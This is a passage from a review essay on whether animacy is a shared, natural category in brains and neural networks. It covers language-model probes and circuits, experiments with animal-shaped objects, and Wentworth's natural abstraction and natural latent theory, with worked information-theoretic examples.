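There is very little direct evidence on this point, and none of these studies of generators uses RSA to compare a generator's animate–inanimate division with the brain's. Researchers could do this fairly simply by adding the same amount of noise to each of the 92 pictures that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used, recording the activity inside a generator with no text encoder, and comparing its dissimilarity matrix with the human one without reweighting. Repeating this at different noise levels would show whether animals separate from objects before finer groups appear. Video generators would be especially interesting to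 test because they have learned from movement, and the ability to move explains parts of the cortical map better than animacy does.

### Odd-one-out choices by language models

Language models can do the odd-one-out task without brain data, and those that work from names alone do it without pictures. Du and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects and summarised them with 66 dimensions, close to the 68 that Mahner and colleagues found for people. The choices covered fewer than one in 200 of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

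A similar number of dimensions does not mean that the dimensions are the same or that animacy is the largest. As with the human dimensions, a broad division such as animacy may be spread over several narrower dimensions, so researchers would have to add up each one's contribution to the distance between animals and other things.

### Animacy as a direction among words

Li looked for animacy as a single direction in the activity of two language models from 2018 and 2019, BERT and GPT-2. The study took common nouns for animals, people and objects, along with pronouns, and recorded the activity that each word evoked in up to 30 sentences. In each layer, it averaged the activity for the animal words and for the object words and subtracted one from the other:

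**a** = **v**(animals) − **v**(objects)

A word's animacy score is its position along this direction, **w·a** / ‖**a**‖, where **w** is the word's average activity and ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**.

Animals scored highest in every layer of BERT, followed by humans and then objects. The order was the same in every layer of GPT-2 except the last, though the difference between animals and humans was significant in only four of its twelve layers. Li concludes that the method captures how animate things seem to people, who also rate animals at least as high as humans.

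However, part of this order is built into the method. The average score of the animal words minus the average score of the object words is

[**v**(animals) − **v**(objects)]·**a** / ‖**a**‖ = ‖**a**‖

which is always positive. Animals would come out above objects even if the words had random activity patterns. The only order that the method leaves open is the position of people and pronouns. Since neither helped to define the direction, they could fall below animals merely because they are not animals. Their position is weak evidence that the models represent people as less animate.

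Some scores also suggest that the direction picks up things other than animacy. In GPT-2, "pond" scored higher than "ponds", and the pronoun "I" scored highest in most layers. A better test would define the direction using words for some animals, people and objects, then measure where other words fall along it. It would also report how much of the variation between words lies along that direction.

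### Circuits that expect an engineer or a storm

A direction in a network's activity may have no effect on what the network does. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) therefore looks for the parts of four language models that cause them to predict an animate word. It uses pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". The first could end with "engineer" and the second with "storm".

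The result for each sentence was the model's average score for more than 400 nouns for people minus its average score for a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. A model succeeded on a pair of sentences if the result was positive for the sentence that needed a person and negative for the other. The models succeeded on 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, where chance was 25%.

The researchers then treated each model as a network of components joined by connections, and looked for a small set of connections, or circuit, that could produce this behaviour. They ran the model on "The bridge was flooded by the" but replaced the signals along the chosen connections with those from "The bridge was inspected by the". If *m* is the difference in scores, the circuit's faithfulness is

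[m(patched) − m(flooded)] / [m(inspected) − m(flooded)]

Suppose *m* is 2 for "inspected" and −1 for "flooded". If replacing the signals raises *m* from −1 to 1.55, the faithfulness is 2.55/3, or 0.85, the level the researchers required.

In the model Qwen 3, a circuit with 1.74% of the connections was enough. The other three models needed between 7% and 13%, spread over early, middle and late layers. Punzo and colleagues note that these circuits are larger and more spread out than those others have found for tasks such as comparing numbers. Even so, cutting only the 20 most important connections almost eliminated the behaviour, while cutting random ones had no comparable effect. This result is stronger evidence than successful decoding because it shows that the models use the information. It applies only to sentences the models had already handled correctly, since the researchers left out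 the rest.

They then tested whether the same circuits worked with sentences from another collection, with proper names instead of common nouns as completions, and with both changes at once. The table shows each whole model's accuracy, followed by its original circuit's accuracy.

| Model | New sentences | Proper names | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85%, 95% | 100%, 69% | 86%, 5% |
| Gemma 3 | 92%, 70% | 100%, 83% | 84%, 47% |
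| Llama 3.2 | 89%, 91% | 100%, 89% | 94%, 17% |
| Qwen 3 | 84%, 33% | 100%, 79% | 94%, 52% |

Most circuits still worked reasonably well with one change but not with both, although the whole models still did well. The models must therefore also use other connections to distinguish animate from inanimate completions. The researchers searched for new circuits using proper names, and these only partly overlapped with the original ones. If animacy were one general abstraction inside these models, a circuit for it should transfer more easily. But the models may have a general representation of animacy and use different connections to apply it to different sentences.

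The experiment also uses a narrow version of animacy, because all the animate completions were nouns for people. Much of the relevant information came from the verb, and the models already separated the two kinds of verb at their earliest stage. They may have learned from human writing that people inspect things and storms flood them, without grouping people with other animals. Sentences such as "The postman was bitten by the" would test this, since the natural completion is "dog".

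## Animal-shaped objects, on which brains and networks disagree

Almost everything that looks like an animal in an ordinary photograph is an animal. A system that responds to animal appearance will therefore sort ordinary photographs in much the same way as one that responds only to real animals, and their dissimilarity matrices can match closely. Zoomorphic objects, such as a cow-shaped mug, are inanimate but made to look like animals, so researchers can use them to test which rule a system follows.

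### Cows, mugs and cow-shaped mugs

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, put together nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object, and a zoomorphic version of that object, such as a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. They compared two category models, an animacy model that groups zoomorphic objects with ordinary objects and an appearance model that groups them with animals.

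The 27 pictures form 351 pairs. Each model predicts a large distance for 162 of them, but the models agree on only 81 of these, the pairs of an animal and an ordinary object. The correlation between the models is therefore

r = [81/351 − (162/351)²] / [(162/351)(189/351)] = 0.07

Without the animal-shaped objects, the two models would be identical. In a set of 92 pictures with 45 animals, 45 ordinary objects and two animal-shaped objects, they would still correlate at 0.91, so a typical set of pictures can hardly distinguish them.

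The fMRI analysis covered 16 people, who saw each picture 48 times. In some runs they reported whether the picture showed a living animal, and in others whether it looked like an animal. Participants also arranged the pictures on a screen by similarity. The researchers then ran the pictures through VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, two networks trained to name objects in labelled photographs. The table shows how well each model matched the judgements and the last layer of each network.

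| | Appearance model | Animacy model |
|---|---|---|
| People's similarity judgements | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |

In ventral temporal cortex, by contrast, the appearance model matched the activity significantly better than the animacy model. This was true even while people reported that the cow mug was not a living animal. Neither model matched activity in primary visual cortex, so simple properties such as the position of edges are unlikely to explain the result.

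Only the appearance model matched the back of the region, while both models matched the front. Bracci and colleagues measured how far the front separated two groups by subtracting the average similarity between the groups from the average similarity within them. By this measure, the front distinguished zoomorphic objects from real animals, but less than it distinguished either from ordinary objects. Its response to a duck-shaped kettle was more similar to its response to a duck than to its responses to other animals. It was not reliably more similar to its response to an ordinary kettle than to its responses to other objects, though with only nine sets of pictures the test could have missed a small effect.

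The networks matched people's judgements but not the activity in part of the same people's brains. The judgements may differ from activity in the cortex because people had time to think about what the objects were. Bracci and colleagues suggest that results from a task based on reaction times, such as visual search, might match that activity better.

The networks' last layer has one score for each label, and the right label for a cow mug is the name of an object. This could exaggerate how strongly that layer groups the mug with objects, but the animacy model matched the networks better than the appearance model in every layer. The appearance model's correlation rose to about 0.2 in late layers, then fell to around zero at the last layer. The networks therefore represented some of the resemblance to animals, but it had little effect on their output.

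### When the animal-like response begins

Both networks pass signals only from the first layer to the last. The brain also has feedback connections, and a response that depends on them should build up after the first signals have passed through. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, looked for this build-up by recording EEG from 30 people as they saw the same 27 pictures for half a second each.

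The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the three groups of pictures from the EEG signal. The classifiers could tell zoomorphic objects from ordinary objects almost as well as they could tell animals from ordinary objects. Performance on both comparisons first peaked just over 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Telling zoomorphic objects from animals was significantly harder for most of the period from 80 to 272 milliseconds. After that, zoomorphic objects were about as easy to tell from animals as from ordinary objects.

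The similarity to animals held across the different sets. When Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on eight sets and tested it on the ninth, it often confused the animal with the zoomorphic object but seldom confused the zoomorphic object with the ordinary one. The question people were answering affected only the late part of the response.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the animal-like response arises as signals first pass through the visual system, so the networks' lack of feedback cannot explain why they respond differently. The evidence against slow feedback is strong, but fast feedback is harder to rule out because the appearance model's advantage was clearest between 160 and 200 milliseconds, which may leave time for signals to pass back and forth between neighbouring visual areas. The EEG signal's match to the front of ventral temporal cortex was also weak at first and peaked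 at about 156 milliseconds, so the earliest part of the effect probably comes from further back.

Jozwik, Cichy and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Five animacy dimensions and the CLIP model explain complementary components*, reanalysed the EEG responses to the 128 pictures chosen to separate five properties of animacy, this time including CLIP in the analysis. CLIP contributed uniquely to explaining the responses between 140 and 196 milliseconds. Animal appearance again contributed uniquely only later, between 239 and 301 milliseconds, well after the response that Chen and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible if CLIP captures many of the visual features behind the early response and leaves only a later part unexplained.

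### Training a network to group cow mugs with cows

If a lack of feedback doesn't explain the disagreement, the networks' training might. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) compared AlexNet trained on ordinary labelled photographs with versions trained in other ways. They tested each network on 99 new pictures, 33 each of animals, zoomorphic objects and ordinary objects. To compare the networks with the brain, they used the 27 pictures and the fMRI data from the 2019 experiment.

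The table shows how well the two category models matched each network, how far zoomorphic objects were from animals and from ordinary objects, and how well the network matched the front of ventral temporal cortex. A distance of 1 is the average for that network.

| Training | Appearance model | Animacy model | Distance to animals | Distance to objects | Match with cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
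| Labelled photographs (baseline) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Animals against objects | 0.03 | 0.53 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Shape over texture | 0.07 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 0.81 | not given |
| Everyday categories | 0.09 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| With feedback connections | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Images with text (CLIP) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
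| Zoomorphic objects labelled as objects | 0.13 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Zoomorphic objects labelled as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 0.18 |

The brain's specialisation for animals, faces and bodies might extend to things that resemble them. To test this, Duyck and colleagues retrained one copy of AlexNet to separate animals from objects and another to separate faces, bodies and objects, using no animal-shaped objects in the training. In both copies, retraining moved the representations of animal-shaped objects closer to those of ordinary objects.

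Another possibility is that networks rely too much on texture. A china cow has roughly the shape of a cow but the texture of a cup. The researchers tested a version of AlexNet trained on pictures altered so that local texture didn't help identify them. When shape and texture conflicted, this version followed texture about 23% of the time, compared with 57% for ordinary AlexNet. But it still grouped animal-shaped objects with other objects.

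Training on 565 categories that matter in daily life did not reverse the grouping either, nor did adding feedback connections, which fits the EEG results. CLIP was the only exception among the alternatives; it placed zoomorphic objects halfway between animals and ordinary objects. A captioning program built on CLIP described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, and mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine zoomorphic objects. Even so, CLIP matched the cortex no better than the baseline.

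Only the network trained to label zoomorphic objects as animals grouped them with animals. It also best matched the front of ventral temporal cortex, at 0.18. The paper gives the baseline's match as 0.08 in some comparisons and 0.05 in others, but the improvement is significant either way. The networks did not reliably differ in how well they matched the back of the region.

Duyck and colleagues found similar trends in AlexNet and VGG, and the team behind the benchmark Brain-Score found that a wide range of other networks also grouped zoomorphic objects with objects. The test won second place in the neural track of a competition for new benchmarks that Brain-Score (2024) announced.

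### How much the training experiment proves

Duyck and colleagues conclude that explicit training on zoomorphic objects is crucial. Two details of the method weaken this conclusion.

The distance measure limits what the results from the retrained networks can show. The networks retrained on two categories have only two output units, so each picture evokes two numbers. The pairs of numbers for two pictures correlate at exactly 1 if the same unit is higher in both, and at −1 if it is not. Before scaling, every distance is therefore 0 or 2, and the dissimilarity matrix reflects only the labels the network gave the pictures. If a network labelled all the real animals and ordinary objects correctly, the ratio of the two distances in the table can be used to estimate how it labelled the zoomorphic objects. By this estimate, the network trained on animals and objects labelled about 80% of them as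 objects, and the network trained to accept them as animals labelled about three-quarters of them as animals. The second figure shows that the training generalised to new pictures, but it is weak evidence of how the network represents them internally. The effects were smaller in the second-to-last layer.

The other is that retraining changed only the last two layers, so training on animals and objects could not produce new features in the earlier layers. It could only use the features learned from 1,000 labels differently. Training on broad categories from the start can have a larger effect. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) sorted photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes and trained networks from scratch on each version. Most of the classes came from splitting the photographs in half along the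 main dimensions of an existing network, so three splits gave eight classes.

Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched human and monkey high-level visual cortex as well as, or better than, networks trained on 1,000 labels. They also matched human odd-one-out choices better than any other network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Mehta and Bonner did not report testing them on animal-shaped objects. People group a cow mug mainly with other mugs, so a network that matches human judgements more closely would not necessarily match how the cortex groups such objects.

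### Where the animal-like response might come from

Duyck and colleagues think experience is the most likely reason for the brain's response to animal-shaped objects. Many infants see toy animals before they see real ones, and adults call the toys by the animals' names. But the results fit an evolutionary explanation equally well, since it is safer to mistake a bush for a lion than to overlook a real lion. In scans, two-month-olds' brains grouped the rubber duck with the animals, which suggests that little experience is needed, although that is only one kind of object.

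The cortex might also respond to eyes, limbs and other animal parts wherever they occur. In *Brain feature maps reveal progressive animal-feature representations in the ventral stream*, Zhang, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) mapped which parts of natural scenes evoked the strongest responses from neurons in monkeys. The neurons favoured animal features over objects in general, and this preference grew from early visual cortex to inferior temporal cortex. In *When Neurons Discover on Their Own*, Zhang and Ponce report that very few artificial networks showed the same preference. If human cortex works similarly, a mug with eyes and legs should evoke an animal-like response without any special training.

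Research on face pareidolia, seeing faces in objects such as clouds or pizza, gives some support to this explanation. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, found that face-selective neurons in macaques responded to illusory faces mainly because of eye-like parts, even when the parts were not arranged like a face. People's perception of illusory faces, however, depended mostly on the arrangement. As with the cow mug, activity in visual cortex and people's judgements depended on different properties of the object.

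The brain treats illusory faces mostly as objects, so they are an imperfect comparison. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) reanalysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people. A model that groups illusory faces with real faces matched the recordings best at 165 milliseconds, with a partial correlation of 0.08. A model that groups them with objects reached 0.20 at 255 milliseconds.

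Gupta and Dobs also compared five versions of VGG-16 trained on different tasks. Only the version trained both to identify individual faces and to name objects relied on eye-like features when it classified illusory faces as faces. None of the networks had been trained on illusory faces, so a humanlike response to a lookalike can be a side effect of other training. Duyck and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet trained on faces, and it grouped zoomorphic objects with objects. They did not report a network trained to identify individual animals as well as objects, which would be the closest equivalent to Gupta and Dobs's network trained on both tasks.

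### Newer networks

AlexNet dates from 2012, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet from 2014, and CLIP from 2021. Nobody appears to have published results for image networks from 2025 or 2026 on the test with matched animals, objects and animal-shaped objects, so the disagreement is well established only for older networks.

A newer network would not necessarily be closer to the brain. Diaz (2025) compared AlexNet and several later networks, including DINOv2, with ventral-stream responses to 72 inanimate objects. Without reweighting, AlexNet matched the brain as well as the later networks or better. But the comparison included no animals, so it does not show how the later networks represent a cow mug.

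Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, ran a related test on a version of CLIP, using about 1,200 pictures they had collected of real things and lookalikes. The pictures covered 16 categories, 12 of them animals, and the lookalikes included toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. Much as Li did for animacy in language models, they subtracted the average activity for real examples from the average for lookalikes. They averaged this difference over 15 categories and used the resulting direction to classify pictures from the sixteenth. This was correct about 88% of the time, while always answering "lookalike" would have been correct about 58% of the time. CLIP therefore represents the difference between a real thing and a lookalike in a similar way across categories.

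This direction may partly reflect the difference between a photograph of a living thing and a drawing or a piece of plastic. That difference also applies to cars and houses, so this is not a direction for animacy. But it shows that a network's activity can encode both that something looks like a dog and that it is not a real one. Whether the picture is closer to dogs or to objects then depends on how much each kind of information contributes to the distances. This would explain why zoomorphic objects lie halfway between the two in CLIP.

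### A different rule or a different edge

The brain and the networks arguably share a division between animals and objects and differ only in where its boundary lies. All the systems that Bracci and colleagues tested, apart from the primary visual cortex, separated real animals from ordinary objects. The correlation between the two rules on the nine sets of pictures is low because the researchers chose to include many difficult cases. Animal-shaped objects are rare in most places, so systems following the two rules could still agree about most of what people see.

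Disagreement about a few cases can reveal a difference in rules. Someone who recognises fish by their shape and someone who recognises them by their anatomy will agree about herring and trout but not about dolphins. They are using different properties that usually occur together, rather than the same concept of fish with a slightly different boundary. The back of ventral temporal cortex and the older networks also seem to differ in this way. The front of the region is less clear, because its activity reflects both appearance and animacy.

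The training experiment suggests that photographs alone do not determine how a system should classify a cow mug. Duyck and colleagues trained two networks on the same pictures, with animal-shaped objects labeled as animals for one and as objects for the other, and each network learned to classify them according to its labels. Both networks still separated real animals from ordinary objects, but this is weak evidence that the division comes from the pictures, because both sets of labels also made it.

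The mismatch is therefore evidence against the claim that the cortex and these networks share a representation of animacy itself. They could still separate most animals from most objects in the same way.

It is also uncertain whether the networks' rule is about animacy. As in Boger and Firestone's visual anagrams, all the objects are man-made, so the networks may be separating natural things from manufactured ones. Driftwood that happens to look like a deer would help to distinguish these possibilities. An animal that looks like an object, such as a stick insect, would be equally useful. If ventral temporal cortex follows appearance, it should respond to the insect more as it does to twigs than as it does to other animals.

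## What a natural abstraction is, and whether animacy qualifies

Brains and networks can classify a cow-shaped mug differently and still share a division that is a feature of the world. To decide whether animacy is such a division, we need to define what makes a summary a feature of the world rather than of whoever uses it. The most developed attempt at a definition comes from John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

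### The hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), has three parts. Abstractability is the claim that a few variables can summarise whatever information about a physical system is relevant far away from it, even if the system is very complicated. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use the same summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners learn to use roughly the same ones.

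A gear shows what "relevant far away" means. It contains a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting what the far end of the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Noise in the parts between makes every other detail about the atoms useless for that prediction. Chaos can have the same effect over time. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box still help with prediction.

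"Animal" looks like a summary of this kind. Someone who learns that an animal is behind a hedge can predict that it will move, eat and react to noise, without knowing anything about its cells. But learning that it is a dog would allow all these predictions and more, so it is not obvious whether "animal" or "dog" is the natural summary.

The hypothesis matters for alignment because people care about things like trees and other people, not about the positions of particles. If an AI system's internal picture of the world contained nothing corresponding to a person, it would be hard even to specify that the system should not harm people. If the hypothesis is true, a capable system will have learned roughly the same concepts as people, and the remaining problem is to find them and refer to them.

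### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical definition. A latent variable is one that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In an example from *A visual guide to natural latents*, someone measures the height and colour of flowers in a field of red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Height and colour are correlated across the field but not within either species. Species is a latent variable that explains the correlation, and either measurement is enough to identify a flower's species.

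Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, such as height and colour. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that each part is enough by itself to determine Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets the first condition contains all the information that the parts share, and one that also meets the second contains nothing else. Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and given the temperature, the motion of molecules in one region does not help predict the motion of molecules in the other.

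Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, written I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part. It is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

Some sets of observations have no natural latent. For example, two flips of a bent coin are independent given the coin's bias, but you can't work out the bias from one flip. Two batches of 500 flips do have a natural latent, the bias, because each batch gives a good estimate of it. Each part has to be large enough to give such an estimate. A single pixel from a photograph of a dog gives almost no clue that it shows a dog, so animacy could be a natural latent only over larger pieces, or over features such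 as a face or a way of moving.

An earlier post with the same main title, *Natural Latents* (2023), uses a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the latent be recoverable when any one part is missing. Many more variables meet this condition, but the guarantees loosen as the number of parts grows.

### When two learners' latents must correspond

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that the value of Bob's latent determines the value of hers. They also assume that Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same parts and that both latents satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure if and only if her latent is natural. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

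The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of each, it satisfies redundancy.

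With approximate conditions, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most

mediation error of Bob's latent + 2 × redundancy error of Alice's latent

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The two majorities nearly always match, so knowing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about either majority.

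The assumptions are demanding because Alice and Bob must already make identical predictions, whereas two real learners will have seen different data. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies a related case in which the predictions are only similar. Each learner's model of the world is a transducer, a system with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations. Some simple patterns of behaviour have models whose hidden states do not correspond to each other, even approximately. If the states are points in a finite-dimensional space and change only by linear maps, the smallest models of sufficiently similar behaviour do correspond, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Whether learners converge can therefore depend on the form of their models as well as on the world.

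Mediation is also a strong assumption for many of the networks that researchers have compared with the brain. Learning to name objects in photographs doesn't require a network's representations to explain all the correlations between the parts of a picture, such as those between a bird's beak and its feathers, so the theorem does not directly apply to a network trained this way.

### The 2023 critique

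Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, before the current definition appeared. They agreed abstractions were worth studying but thought the theorems supported few of the hypothesis's main claims.

Their first objection was that information theory doesn't account for how a system encodes information. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one system stores a message and another stores the output of such a function applied to that message, the two contain the same information, but nobody could translate the second into the first. Wentworth agreed and said encoding was the main focus of the work at the time. The 2025 theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists but not that anyone could compute it.

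Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the result depends on how one divides the world into variables. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, you can tell from either one's position which side both are on, so the positions share information. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the critics give a case in which these two quantities share no information. Wentworth replied that there is a preferred division in physics, because things mostly affect what is near them, and that combining variables from distant places is unnatural. One of the critics still doubted this, because centres of mass are a reasonable way to describe large numbers of particles.

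A third objection was that the early theorems concerned infinite distances. A gear's rotation affects things a few feet away, but noise wipes out any information about it before it reaches another galaxy. The same is true of nearly everything else people have words for. Wentworth accepted this objection too. The later definition is a substantial improvement on this point because it applies to a finite number of parts and allows for error.

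The critics also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and planned to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the abstractions in any environment so that researchers could compare them with human concepts. Nearly two years later, nobody had run a major test. Wentworth replied that there had been some simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that the aim at that stage was to find the right theory rather than produce a defensible proof.

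### Beaks and feathers

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss animacy. The analysis below applies their definition to it using invented numbers, and the conclusions are not theirs.

Suppose that half of all things are objects, a quarter are birds and a quarter are mammals. An observer can see each thing's mouth and covering, if it has them. Every bird has a beak and feathers, every mammal has a muzzle and fur, and no object has a mouth, feathers or fur.

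Animacy passes the redundancy test, because either the mouth or the covering is enough to tell an animal from an object. It fails the mediation test, because the mouth and the covering are still correlated among animals, so animacy does not contain all the information they share. For an observer who knows only that something is an animal, the probability that it has feathers is 1/2, but seeing a beak raises that probability to 1.

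The mouth and the covering share 1.5 bits of information. The table shows how much of this each summary captures. All the summaries satisfy redundancy.

| Summary | Captured | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or object | 1.00 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Bird or anything else | 0.81 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Mammal or anything else | 0.81 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Bird, mammal or object | 1.50 bits | 0 bits |

Only the last summary is a natural latent. Animacy is the best of the two-valued summaries, but that depends on the proportions of birds, mammals and objects. If half of all things were birds and the rest were equally divided between mammals and objects, "bird or anything else" would capture 1 bit and animacy 0.81 bits. The best two-valued summary is the one that comes closest to splitting the things in half, as with the share of variance in a set of pictures.

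Part of the theorem still applies to animacy. The half of the proof that makes Alice's latent a function of Bob's assumes nothing about hers except redundancy, so every latent that satisfies mediation determines whether a thing is an animal. Any learner who fully explains the correlation between mouths and coverings therefore has the information needed to separate animals from objects. They also have the information needed to separate birds from everything else, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the learner to group birds with mammals.

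Broad categories tend to fail mediation, and using finer ones does not fully solve the problem. Birds differ among themselves, and one with a hooked beak is more likely to have talons, so "bird" fails mediation for the same reason that "animal" does. Still narrower categories, such as "barn owl", leave less unexplained but tend to fail redundancy, because they are harder to recognise from every part. A scrap of down may show that an animal is a bird without revealing its species.

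### What a cow-shaped mug does to redundancy

Redundancy fails for animacy when one part of a thing suggests an animal and another suggests an object, as with the face and handle of a cow-shaped mug. How much this matters depends on how common such objects are.

Suppose a set contains 50 animals, 49 ordinary objects and one cow-shaped mug, and one of the two observed parts is whether a thing has an animal's face. Of the 51 things with faces, 50 are animals, so the average uncertainty about animacy after seeing this part is only 0.07 bits. If the other part is equally reliable, any latent that exactly satisfies mediation determines animacy to within 0.14 bits.

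Bracci and colleagues used 27 pictures, a third of which showed animals, a third ordinary objects and a third animal-shaped objects. Half of the 18 things that look like animals are not animals, so knowing what a thing looks like leaves an average of 0.67 bits of uncertainty about whether it is an animal. The total uncertainty about animacy in this set is only 0.92 bits. If the other part were no more reliable, the theorem's limit would be 1.33 bits, which is more than the total, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

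In the first of these worlds, "is an animal" and "looks like an animal" are almost the same variable. One learner could use the first and another the second, and both would meet the redundancy condition almost equally well. They would still disagree about objects that only look like animals, such as cow-shaped mugs. The back of ventral temporal cortex and the older image networks differ in roughly this way. The definition allows such disagreements as long as the cases are rare.

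The weaker form of redundancy is easier to satisfy. An observer who knows many features of the mug can ignore its face and still conclude from the handle, the china and the lack of movement that it is an object. Beaks and feathers are still a problem, because the weaker form leaves the mediation condition unchanged.

### Repairs

One could accept animacy as an approximate natural latent. In the example it leaves 0.5 bits unexplained, and the definition sets no limit on how large an error may be. *A visual guide to natural latents* describes one latent with a mediation error of 0.9 bits and leaves it to the reader to decide whether that is small. But the error grows with the variety of animals. If half of all things are animals and they come in *k* equally common kinds, each of which is recognisable from either part, animacy leaves

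½ log₂ k

bits unexplained. With eight kinds this is 1.5 bits, more than the 1 bit that animacy captures. Since there are far more than eight recognisable kinds of animal, this repair is weak.

We could also choose coarser observables. Suppose the two parts are whether a thing has eyes and whether it moves by itself. Birds and mammals are alike in both, so once an observer knows that something is an animal, knowing which kind it is adds no information about either part. Animacy is now a natural latent, but "bird, mammal or object" is not, because the observer can't tell a bird from a mammal using either part. In the real world, animacy doesn't match these features perfectly, since dolls have eyes and some animals, such as mussels, don't.

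This repair is open to the objection about the choice of variables. If the parts were whether a thing has wheels and whether it has a number plate, "vehicle" would count as natural, and a dog would fall into the same group as a teapot. *A visual guide to natural latents* calls a category natural only relative to a set of data. If someone painted every tulip in a field blue, the best categories for that field would change. To show that animacy is natural for learners in general, one would have to show that they all need to predict things like self-movement. Animals that hunt or flee plausibly need to, but this is less plausible for a network trained only on still photographs.

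The parts could also be large random samples of animals instead of features of a single thing. The latent would then be the general facts about animals, including the fact that beaks go with feathers. Two large samples will reveal nearly the same facts, and given those facts the samples are independent. Animals now pass both tests, but this doesn't show that they form a natural group, because any other population that can be randomly sampled also passes, such as things that weigh less than a kilogram.

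A hierarchy of latents is more promising. *Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of the same name as similar to natural latents in its goals and methods. In this theory, a model can have many latents, each attached to the observables it helps explain. A model is better if, for every group of observables, the latents attached to them contain little information that the observables don't.

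Suppose an observer can see all four features: eyes, self-movement, mouth and covering. A single latent with the values "bird", "mammal" and "object" would contain 1.5 bits, but whether something has eyes carries only 1 bit, so the latent contains more than is needed to explain it. A better model has two levels. A latent for "animal or object" is attached to all four features, and another for "bird or mammal" is attached only to the mouth and the covering. This model fits perfectly. In condensation, if two learners have perfect models of the same observables, their top-level latents determine each other, so both must represent animacy.

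Animacy is a separate latent in this model because animals share some features that do not distinguish one kind of animal from another. If the observer could see only the mouth and the covering, animacy and kind of animal would be attached to the same features, and under the theory they would count as a single latent. The beak-and-feathers test is therefore a good argument against treating animacy as a complete summary of animals, but it gives little reason to reject animacy as one level of a hierarchy.

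However, the example has a single top level only because its features are simple. Real features group objects in different, overlapping ways. Fruit and animals have irregular natural textures, while cars and animals move. With enough features of both kinds, a good model would need several broad latents attached to overlapping groups of features, and animacy would be one of them. Such a model would be closer to the cortical maps that Stoinski and colleagues found, in which animacy was one of many overlapping properties, than to a tree with animacy at the top.

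### Natural does not mean first

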